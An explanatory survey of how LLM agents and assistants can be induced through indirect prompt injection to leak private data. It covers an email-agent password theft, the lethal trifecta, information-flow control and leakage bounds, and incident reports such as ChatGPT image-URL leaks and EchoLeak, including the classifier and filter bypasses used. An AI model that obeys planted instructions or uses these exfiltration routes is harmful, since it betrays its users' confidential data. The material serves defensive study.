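# How LLM applications can be made to leak confidential data to untrusted components, and how systems prevent it

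## How private data enters and leaves an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot open a mailbox or send a message. An LLM application is software that gives a model these abilities, such as an email assistant or a chatbot that can search both the web and a company's files. People let these applications read private material, and the applications also read material written by outsiders. This combination lets someone who controls part of the outside text, or one of the tools the application uses, induce the application to send private data to a party with no right to it. Security researchers call this transfer exfiltration.

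### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application is built around a model, which receives text and returns text. Ordinary software from the application's developer assembles the model's input, holds the access tokens for the user's accounts, and carries out the operations that the model requests. This software connects to data sources such as mailboxes, shared drives, databases and web pages. It may also connect to third-party tools, which are functions that another company or individual wrote and often runs on its own servers. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting models to tools and data sources. The user reads the output in a chat window or page. This display also handles data if it loads images or shows clickable links, because it can then contact outside servers.

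These parts deserve different degrees of trust. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) ranks the parties by authority, with the human user at the top, followed by the organisation that deploys the application, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and finally the tools. Permission should originate with the user and narrow as it passes down the ranking. The paper tracks separately where content came from and where it can flow, because something like an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of text from strangers. The supply of tools is large and loosely controlled. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

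### The tool-call cycle

A model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a loop between the model and the software around it, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same one:

1. The software sends the model its context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: system instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and a list of available tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a description of its purpose and the arguments it takes.
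2. The model generates either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a piece of structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments.
3. The software reads the call and executes it, using whatever credentials it holds for that service.
4. The software adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply that contains no tool call.

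If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model outputs the name of a weather function with "Paris" as its argument. The developer's software queries a weather service and adds the temperature to the conversation, and the model writes a sentence for the user. An agent is a model that runs in this loop, choosing its next step after reading each result. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so several searches can run before the developer's software receives a response.

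After the model outputs a tool call, ordinary code could always inspect it and refuse to execute it, and most of the stronger defences work at this point. But the model reads whatever a tool returns as more input, in the same form as the user's own request, which makes confidential data harder to protect.

### One stream of text

OpenAI (2025) published the input format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message starts with a marker and a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), followed by the content and a closing marker. The software joins all the messages into a single sequence. OpenAI also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system messages highest and tool outputs lowest.

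The model learns to follow that order in training, but no mechanism enforces it. System and user instructions travel as plain text in one channel, separated only by special tokens (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024, *Whispers in the Machine*). Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers now largely prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database cannot interpret a user's input as part of it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that no equivalent exists for language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

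Measurements of models' internal activations support this account. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify from these activations which role marker enclosed a passage. They used identical passages under every marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. They then marked text written by real users as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still assigned a probability of 76 to 88% to "user", which suggests that the markers did not determine how the models represented the text. This affected behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised a web page containing a planted command to upload a private file. The command succeeded 2% of the time when the classifiers rated it least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text. The four models had between 20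 and 120 billion parameters, so larger models may represent the same text differently.

Developers commonly help a model distinguish instructions from data by putting delimiters around outside text and adding a warning about it. This helps but creates no hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the model's architecture. It rotates the numerical representation of every token that arrives as data, so the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document. Without any training against attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The remaining success rate on the second benchmark is still a serious risk if an attacker can try more than once.

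Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read while doing a task for someone else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text on a web page or in an email and wait for another person's application to retrieve it. They were already considering personal assistants that read email, access private data and send messages.

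### A worked example: the email summary

Evertz and colleagues built such a setup, with an agent connected to a Google Mail and a Google Drive account. The attack succeeded in 99% of their attempts, although the agent had instructions to keep passwords secret.

The user begins by asking for a summary of the latest email. At this point the user has all the relevant authority, which is the right to read the mailbox, open the stored files and send mail. The application has some of that authority because the user earlier connected both accounts to it. The attacker can only send the user a message, as anyone with the user's address can. The user trusts the application's software and the two Google services, with good reason.

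Next, the model generates a call to read the inbox, and the software executes it with the user's credentials. The call is authorised, and the task requires it. The mail service works correctly and returns the latest message, which the attacker wrote. A trusted component has now added untrusted text to the context, beside the user's request. This system doesn't label the text as written by a stranger, as some systems would, so no later check can take the message's origin into account.

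The planted text directs the agent to find a certain file in cloud storage. The model generates the call and the software runs it. The storage service correctly accepts the credentials, which belong to the file's owner, and returns the contents, in this case a document with a four-digit password. But the attacker's text determined the action, not the user's request. If the run stopped here, there would be unauthorised access to private data but no leak, because no outsider has seen the password.

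Finally, the model generates a call to send an email to the attacker's address with the password in the body. The software executes this call too, and the mail service receives what looks like any other message from the account's owner. The email is the outgoing channel, a term for any effect of a model's output that an outsider can observe. The attacker did not log in to either account or alter the model or its system instructions.

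### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had allowed it to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

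Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and the system, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. The email agent has a similar problem. The attacker supplies a file name and an address, the agent supplies the permission to act on them, and neither service can detect that these details and the permission came from different people.

Writers on agent security use the term "confused deputy" in two senses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the narrower one, in which an agent is a confused deputy when it reaches a resource that it is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks a company agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its administrator's rights. The remedy is to make the agent act with the employee's permissions.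 *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses the wider sense, which also covers an agent that exercises a user's authority on behalf of another party. The same remedy would not prevent the email theft, which fits this wider sense, because the agent never exceeded the user's permissions.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it. The formal analysis in *DelegateGuard* shows that capabilities can stop an agent from sending data to destinations outside its grant, or from widening the grant. But *DelegateGuard* also proves that no capability monitor that ignores what the agent sends and how much can prevent a leak through a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. An agent with permission to email anyone has such a destination.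 David C is more pessimistic, calling LLMs "inherently confusable", and advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what those can do.

### Three conditions for theft

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things, namely access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. In the worked example these were the stored file, the planted message and the ability to send mail. The cloud storage was not essential, because a mailbox both contains private correspondence and accepts messages from strangers. An agent that can read and send mail therefore meets all three conditions with a single tool. Willison also describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read private code repositories as well as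 public issues, where anyone can post text, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

An agent that meets the conditions makes theft possible, but a given attack may still fail because a model does not respond to planted text the same way every time. The conditions are useful in design because removing any one of them blocks this route to theft, whatever the model does. Outward communication is the hardest to remove in practice because so many ordinary functions provide it. A tool that fetches a web address can send data out in the request, and so can a display that loads an image. Even so, Willison observed that vendors who fixed such flaws in their products usually did so by closing the outgoing channel. People who combine tools from several sources themselves have no vendor to do this for them.

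A malicious third-party tool can both supply untrusted content and carry data out, so an agent that uses one can leak private data in its context. OpenAI notes that its software inserts tool definitions into the system message, so the model reads the tool author's description before the user's request. The tool's results enter the context later, which gives the author another way to put text there. Every argument that the model puts into a call goes to whoever operates the tool. If the description asks for more information than the task needs and the model supplies it, the call itself leaks the data, without an email or a suspicious web address.

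The official documentation of the Model Context Protocol states that applications should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and must obtain the user's explicit consent before exposing data to a server or invoking a tool. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these rules, so each application has to implement them. A user who approves a tool based on its description is relying on text that may be false.

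### Other ways that models disclose information

Theft through an agent differs from training data extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to reproduce passages it memorised in its parameters during training. In the email example, the password entered the context through a tool during the run, so a model trained on nothing confidential would have leaked it too.

A jailbreak tries to get past a model's safety training so that it produces something its developer trained it to refuse, and the person doing it is usually the user. Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, works against the user, and each action it calls for may be harmless on its own. Finding a file and emailing it are everyday requests to an assistant, so a model that refuses every dangerous request may still carry them out. The methods overlap, and Evertz and colleagues adapted several jailbreaks for their attacks on agents.

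An agent can overshare by accident, without any attacker. When it fills in a form or writes to a colleague, it may include a detail that was in the context and seemed relevant but that the recipient should not have. Whether this counts as a leak depends on who receives it. A social security number is appropriate in a message to the tax authorities but not in one to an online shop. Evertz and colleagues avoided having to judge this by planting a fixed secret string and counting a leak whenever it appeared in output that the attacker could observe. This makes attacks easy to measure, but it leaves out paraphrased secrets and the many cases where people would disagree about what is private. A filter that catches planted instructions does nothing about oversharing, which involves no such instructions, but a check on which data may go to which recipient can stop both attacks and oversharing.

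## Formal models of a leak

Researchers need an exact definition of a leak before they can count leaks or prove that a system prevents them. Evertz and colleagues define a leak of the secret string s used in their tests. They treat a run as a transcript containing the system instructions, the user's request and a series of items a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Each item is either a message from the agent or a tool call with its arguments and result. A leak occurs when s appears verbatim in an item that the attacker can observe.

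The formula in the definition checks only whether s appears in the transcript, but the next sentence adds that the attacker must be able to observe the item. This condition is needed because a secret enters the transcript as soon as the agent reads the file containing it.

The test misses encoded and inferred secrets as well as paraphrased ones. An agent could write the password's digits as words, or put two digits in each of two emails. An outsider could also infer a fact from what the agent does, such as which web page it opens after reading a medical file. Evertz and colleagues call their measure a conservative lower bound because a system that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect information that is harder to recognise. A high leak rate on this test is strong evidence of a problem, but a rate of zero would not show that the agent protects confidential information.

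### Labels and the join rule

Information-flow control tracks where data came from, so it does not depend on wording. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels over as the agent combines data, and checks them before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) set out a version for agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and built it into FIDES, a planner (the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next).

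A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source. Labels of each kind are ordered by ⊑, from least to most restricted. In the simplest case, public ⊑ secret, so public data may flow into a secret file but secret data may not flow into a public one. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted data may flow anywhere but untrusted data may not flow into places that require trusted input. A system that tracks both gives each item a pair of labels, with (trusted, public) the least restricted pair and (untrusted, secret) the most.

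Data derived from several inputs takes the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Combining public and secret data gives secret data, and combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. A set of labels is a lattice if every pair has both a join and a meet, which is the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either.

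Denning justified the join rule in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). If the sum of a and b could have a looser label than a, a program could set b to zero, compute the sum and obtain a copy of a without its restrictions. A stricter label than the rule requires would achieve nothing, because if a and b may each flow to some destination, a program could send them there separately and combine them on arrival. The join rule therefore cannot express that someone may be entitled to either of two lists but not both, such as one that matches staff numbers to names and another that matches staff numbers to salaries.

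The labels can also name individual readers. Suppose that A, B and C may read document x, while B, C and D may read document y. A summary of both documents could reveal something from either, so only people entitled to read both may have it:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An agent may send the summary to B, C or both, but not to A, who may not read y, or to D, who may not read x. A smaller set of readers is a more restrictive label, so adding a source can shorten the list of readers but never lengthen it. Integrity labels can also be sets of people, listing everyone who may have written the data. That set grows as the agent combines documents, because anyone who could write to x or y could have influenced the summary.

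The model is the hardest step to label because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given output. Costa and colleagues therefore label all of the model's output with the join of the labels on its inputs. *SPA* (2026) describes a system for agents that keep data from one request to the next. The system likewise computes a label for the whole context and checks each tool call against it.

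In the email theft, the attacker's message has an untrusted integrity label, and both the attacker and the user may read it. The password file is trusted, and only the user may read it. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted, and only the user may read anything derived from it. The label stays the same if the model translates the password, spells it out or describes it indirectly, so this method covers disguised secrets that a string search misses.

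Label trackers that tag particular values and then look for them in the output can't catch an unknown encoding once data has passed through a model. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), whose own tracker works this way, argues that this is true of label tracking in general. However, a tracker that labels the model's whole output doesn't need to recognise the encoding, though it also restricts outputs containing nothing confidential. If an agent reads a private file and then writes "Thank you, see you on Monday", the reply inherits the file's restrictions. Costa and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to identify the messages that influenced a response, regenerate it from those messages alone, and give it only their labels.

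### Two policies for agents

Labels prevent nothing until a policy uses them to allow or block an action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases:

- The trusted-action policy permits a tool call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Any argument that matters to security, such as the account number in a payment, must be trusted too.
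- The permitted-flow policy permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read that data. In terms of the example above, the recipients must all belong to {B, C}.

The email theft violates both, because the attacker's message is in the context when the model generates the call, and the attacker is not a permitted reader of the password.

The permitted-flow policy alone does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still induce the agent to send a colleague an unwanted message, provided the colleague may read everything in it. The policy limits what the attacker can achieve, because no data reaches anyone whom its label excludes. The trusted-action policy prevents planted text from triggering the call at all, but it doesn't check who receives the data. A system can require both policies for a release, or accept either:

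| Agent decided on the basis of | Recipients | Both required | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted inputs only | All may read the data | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trusted inputs only | Some may not read it | Blocked | Allowed |
| Some untrusted input | All may read the data | Blocked | Allowed |
| Some untrusted input | Some may not read it | Blocked | Blocked |

Accepting either policy gives robust declassification. Declassification is an authorised release of data to readers whom its label would otherwise exclude, and it is robust if an attacker cannot bring it about. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) explains that data can then reach unauthorised readers only if the system can guarantee that the release is free of adversarial influence. For example, an agent can email a private report to a new adviser at the user's request, without a change to the report's label. If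 the agent has first read a stranger's web page, the system blocks the same email or asks the user to approve it. Costa and colleagues also use the term for a stricter rule, which requires a trusted context for every release.

Robust declassification defends against theft but does little about accidental oversharing. If the context is trusted, the system treats a release as intentional. But Costa and colleagues point out that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. If an agent attaches the wrong private file to a message with no attacker involved, the trusted-action policy allows it. Only a rule that every recipient must be permitted to read the data would stop it.

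Strict policies also block legitimate work. A user may want to send a manager a summary of several emails that the manager didn't receive. The emails make the context untrusted, and the manager isn't on their lists of readers, so the request violates both policies. The system can ask the user to approve the call, or it can ask for endorsement, which is an authorised decision to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential tool call. Endorsing the email replaces ten separate approvals with one decision, but a user who endorses it without noticing planted instructions removes the protection from all ten calls. Their agent offers endorsement but no equivalent for declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the recipient and occasion.

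### What label tracking guarantees

The strongest standard guarantee is noninterference. A program satisfies it if any two runs that start with the same public data show an outsider the same outputs, even when the secrets differ. The outsider then learns nothing about the secrets from the contents of the outputs or from the program's choice of what to output.

Costa and colleagues prove that their agent satisfies a different property, called explicit secrecy. They treat the sequence of steps the agent performed in one run as a fixed function g, which turns the data stored at the start into the data stored at the end. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too. Because g is fixed, the comparison ignores that the agent might have taken different steps if it had started from d₂.

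An agent can satisfy explicit secrecy and still violate noninterference. Suppose it reads a confidential test result and can then call one of two tools, neither of which takes arguments. One tool opens a public page about treatment, and the other opens a public page about general fitness. The agent opens the treatment page if the result is positive and the fitness page if it is negative. An outsider who runs both sites can infer the result from which one receives a request. Explicit secrecy holds because the content of each request is fixed and includes nothing from the result, but noninterference fails because changing the result changes which site receives the request.

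The permitted-flow policy does not catch this, because the call has no arguments whose labels it could check. If the model instead writes the web address as an argument, the cautious rule for labelling model output gives the address the restrictions of the test result, and the system blocks the request. A designer who exempts approved addresses from this check because they are public reopens the channel.

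Denning called the first kind of flow explicit and the second implicit, and showed that an implicit flow can occur even when the conditional assignment doesn't run. In her example, a program sets b to zero if a is zero and otherwise does nothing. If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who later finds it unchanged knows that a is not zero. Similarly, if an agent emails a clinic only after a positive result, the absence of an email reveals a negative one.

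*Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, introduces the property of that name to define what taint trackers guarantee. A taint tracker follows data as a program copies and transforms it but ignores the program's choices between branches. The paper shows that neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other, although explicit secrecy is often described as a weaker form of noninterference and does permit leaks through these choices. For example, a program that prints a secret number if the number is zero, and otherwise prints zero, satisfies noninterference because it always prints zero. It fails explicit secrecy because one of its branches contains an instruction to print the secret.

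Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy because under noninterference an agent could do essentially nothing publicly visible after reading anything confidential. For example, it could not look up a public train timetable after checking the user's calendar. Their proof also does not cover timing or the size of network messages, and it assumes the model is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.

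Models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so a full guarantee would need probabilistic noninterference, under which the secret must not change the probability of anything an outsider can observe. *PACE* (2026) compares its defence against this property but does not claim to achieve it. Verifying the property would require knowing how the agent behaves in every possible context, which inspecting a tool's code or description cannot reveal.

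*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) estimates implicit influence instead, with a test that resembles the two runs in the definition. Before a sensitive call, the system replaces one suspect source in the agent's history with neutral text, and a second model predicts whether the agent would still make the call. If not, the source probably caused the call, and the system raises an alert. The second model also outputs a confidence score, but the score is not a calibrated probability. The test can find influence that label tracking ignores, but it can't prove that there is none. For example, because it replaces one source at a time, it could miss an attack in which two documents each contain enough to prompt the same call.

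### How much a choice can reveal

When a system allows some leakage through choices, a designer can calculate an upper limit on it. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If all 10,000 possible values of a four-digit password are equally likely, an outsider's uncertainty is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

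Let S be the secret, X what the outsider observes, and H the uncertainty about each. The leakage is the reduction in uncertainty about the secret, which *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) writes as I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X). The second term is the uncertainty that remains after the observation. This quantity is symmetric, so it also equals H(X) − H(X | S) and cannot exceed H(X). If X can take only n values, its uncertainty is greatest when all n are equally likely, and is then log₂ n. Therefore

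I(S; X) ≤ H(X) ≤ log₂ n.

A choice between two pages carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 26 links carries at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. With one link for each letter of the alphabet, a series of choices can spell a word. A series of T choices among n links has nᵀ possible sequences, so it carries at most T × log₂ n bits. Three choices among 26 links allow 17,576 sequences, more than the 10,000 possible four-digit passwords. An agent could reveal a four-digit password in three requests to approved addresses, none of which contains a digit.

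The number n must include every outcome an outsider can distinguish. If the agent can open one of the 26 links or none, there are 27 outcomes. If it can open any subset of them, there are 2²⁶ outcomes and the limit rises to 26 bits, even if the outsider ignores the order and timing of the requests. A list of approved addresses therefore limits leakage only if the system also limits how many requests the agent can make.

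These figures are maximums, and an agent that opens links for ordinary reasons will usually reveal less. They also measure the amount of information leaked, not the harm, which can be serious even for a single bit if that bit is the diagnosis, as in the test-result example. Still, a claim that a system blocks hidden channels is more informative with a number, as *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* stresses.

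Costa and colleagues add capacity, meaning how much information a value can carry, to the labels. Their system records whether a value is a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a fixed list, or free text, and a policy can treat these differently. For example, it may let a yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted email influence a consequential action, because the email's author then controls only one bit of the decision. The same approach can permit a small release of confidential data, such as a single bit. The designer still has to decide whether releasing that bit is harmless and count how often an attacker can obtain another.

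### Origins in earlier computer security

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called the service, on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. An application that calls a third-party tool is in a similar position. Lampson observed that a service's incorrect results are evidence that it does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

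He identified three categories of channels through which data can escape. Storage channels include files that the service writes and its owner later reads. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, have a proper purpose but can contain hidden data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. In his example, a program varies its load on the computer so that another program can detect the changes. The two web pages in the test-result example are closest to his legitimate channels, since opening pages is part of the agent's job.

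Lampson's simplest solution was to stop a confined program from calling any other program, but he considered this impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and that a trusted supervisor enforce this. A less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its amount. He estimated that suitably restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The calculation for approved links applies the same idea of limited leakage to an agent.

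Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, presented a mathematical model of a computer that handles data at several levels of secrecy. A program acting for a user may read only data at or below its own level. A second rule, the *-property (read "star property"), restricts writing. In the version in Bell (1974), a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, a program may write only to files at or above the level of everything it is reading. A program with a top-secret file open cannot write to an unclassified one, even if its user has permission to open both. Bell exempted trusted programs, which first had to be shown not to cause the leaks the rule was designed to prevent. *SPA* traces the confidentiality labels used for agents to this model and the integrity labels to a similar one by Biba.

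Denning's lattice generalised such systems. She noted that the read and write rules block implicit flows as well as explicit ones, because a program that has read secret data cannot write anything public. This is essentially the restriction Costa and colleagues rejected as too severe for agents. The rules do not cover covert channels, which Denning excluded from her model. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, also places them outside the scope of these controls.

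A less restrictive option is to analyse the program itself. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, which builds on the lattice model, describes how a compiler can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs. This works because the program's text shows which values each step uses. A language model has no comparable list of steps, so agent designers have to rely on labels and checks outside the model.

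### What the proofs assume

A proof about an agent applies only if the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. If a label lists an unauthorised reader, the permitted-flow policy will approve a leak to that person. Labels must also remain attached when data is stored, because an agent might save a confidential summary to a file and open it in a later session. Kim and colleagues therefore store the label with the file. Without it, the system would have to guess, and a guess of "public" would remove the protection. Changes to labels also need authorisation, because a system that let anyone lower a label could pass every individual check while leaking everything.

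The second assumption is complete mediation, which means that every action that could release data passes through the check. In their main design, Costa and colleagues check policies just before tool calls and treat the agent's reply to the user as harmless. The assumption fails if the chat window loads images from outside servers, because displaying the reply then sends a request that no policy has checked. They note that a system can also check replies where necessary. A short shell command can start programs that read many files and contact several servers, so Kim and colleagues monitor what a command does while it runs instead of judging it from its text.

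A perfectly enforced policy can still be the wrong policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls getting the policy right an open research problem, because users say what they want in ordinary language and the system needs exact rules. *SPA* notes that detailed policies for individual tools can express more than comparing labels can, but the guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

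Researchers also disagree about what to trust. Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the planner's model and the code of the tools, and assume that attacks come only through data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about the model's behaviour, so its security argument would hold even for a model with a hidden flaw. The difference matters for robust declassification, which allows a release to anyone if the context is trusted. A trusted context offers no protection if the model itself is flawed.

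The assumption that tools can be trusted fits current practice least well, because many applications use tools from strangers. *PACE* assumes that the attacker may have written the tool's description and that the defender cannot see inside the tool, which is one reason it claims less. A system that follows the other approach could treat a tool's operator as a recipient of every argument passed to the tool, so that the permitted-flow policy covers the call itself. It would also have to label the tool's description as untrusted. But the description enters the context before the user's request, so under the join rule the whole context would be untrusted from the start, and every consequential action would fail the trusted-action policy.

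## Reported leaks through displayed images and links

An assistant can leak private data to an outsider just by answering its user, even if it has no tool for sending messages. The leak happens when the software that displays the answer contacts an outside server, so checking only tool calls does not catch it. Since 2023, security researchers have found this vulnerability in products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Salesforce and several smaller companies.

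### How displaying an answer sends data

Models usually write their answers in Markdown, which marks headings, links and images with punctuation, and the chat window displays the result as a formatted page. To show an image, the model writes only a web address, and the user's browser then requests the image from the server at that address.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the full address, and that websites commonly log the addresses people request. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction telling the model to display an image from the attacker's server, with private data at the end of the image's address. If the context contains a customer's bank balance, the model writes the balance into the address, the browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the balance in the server's log, even if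 the server returns no image.

The attack has several variants, which differ in what the user has to do:

- A link sends nothing until the user clicks it.
- An image in the answer loads as soon as the answer appears.
- Some messaging services fetch a link themselves to show a preview, so the link sends data without a click.
- If the agent sends its user an email or chat message containing an image, the image may load when the user opens the message.

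Researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does not have to follow a link or approve anything. The victim usually still has to use the assistant normally, for example by asking for a summary.

### ChatGPT and Bing Chat

In early April 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an image-based data leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI. Instructions planted in outside content, such as a web page, could make ChatGPT display an image that sent details of the conversation to the attacker without a click. Rehberger also reported the flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Microsoft fixed it in May 2023, and OpenAI released a fix for ChatGPT in December. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration the day before OpenAI's fix in which Rehberger's server still received conversation details from a consenting victim.

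Microsoft used a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page. One rule lists the domains from which the page may load images. If planted instructions cause the model to write an image address on any other domain, the browser does not request the image. Outsiders can also read the policy and check what it permits.

OpenAI instead added a check on individual addresses. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. The check blocked an address containing a victim's email address. But when Rehberger tried 36 addresses on one website, each standing for a letter or digit, nine passed. Two of these were enough to send the word "hi". With nine addresses to choose from, each request carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits, so leaking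 a long document would take many requests, which OpenAI might notice in its logs. The iPhone app did not have the check.

Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this a "half-baked solution" and expected attackers to find ways around it. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes one that Rehberger found and reported to OpenAI in October 2024. By the time Rehberger wrote the post, the flaw had become more serious because an attacker could also reach the user's earlier conversations. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI stopped the known bypasses around August 2025. OpenAI now generally accepts only addresses that its web crawler has already found or that the user has typed, though an attacker can still spell out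 data with a set of such addresses.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and Teams chats and adding them to the model's context. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, told Microsoft about an attack it named EchoLeak, which needed only one email from an outsider. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account.

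Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to detect injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as if to a human colleague and never mentioning an AI. The email could only have an effect if Copilot retrieved it, so Aim Labs made it long, with sections on topics such as staff induction and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects. In the instructions, Aim Labs asked for the most sensitive information in the context, which could include the chat history and any document Copilot had retrieved.

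Copilot removed external links and images from its answers, but its filter caught only the usual Markdown notation, in which the address directly follows the link text. It missed the form that puts the address on a separate line. An attacker could use this form to leak data if the employee clicked a link. An image written the same way would have loaded without a click, but Copilot's content security policy blocked the attacker's domain.

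The content security policy permitted nearly 30 domains or groups of domains, and Aim Labs searched them for a service that would fetch another address on request. A SharePoint service did, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service required no invitation, so the researchers used an image address that pointed to Teams and contained both the attacker's address and the private data. The browser allowed the request, and Microsoft's server passed the data on. The policy could not stop the server's request because content security policies govern only the browser.

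A check on recipients could fail in the same way. Teams already stores an employee's messages, so a policy might reasonably list it as an authorised reader. The policy would catch EchoLeak only if it also accounted for anyone Teams forwards data to.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now removes images and the overlooked form of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks.

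Most of the evidence about these leaks comes from case reports like this one, in which researchers attack a product and receive data at a server they control. The vendor usually then changes the product. Such a report proves that data can leak from software in real use despite the vendor's protections, but not how often criminals exploit the leak or how often attempts succeed. Aim Labs wrote the email itself and does not report how many attempts failed.

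The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because this kind of theft is hard to notice. Aim Labs' email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image or link. Counting case reports does not give a rate either, because researchers publish the attacks that work, and many of them, including Aim Labs, belong to companies that sell protection against such attacks. Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Willison records in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that xAI closed Rehberger's reports of data leaks in its Grok chatbot as merely informational.

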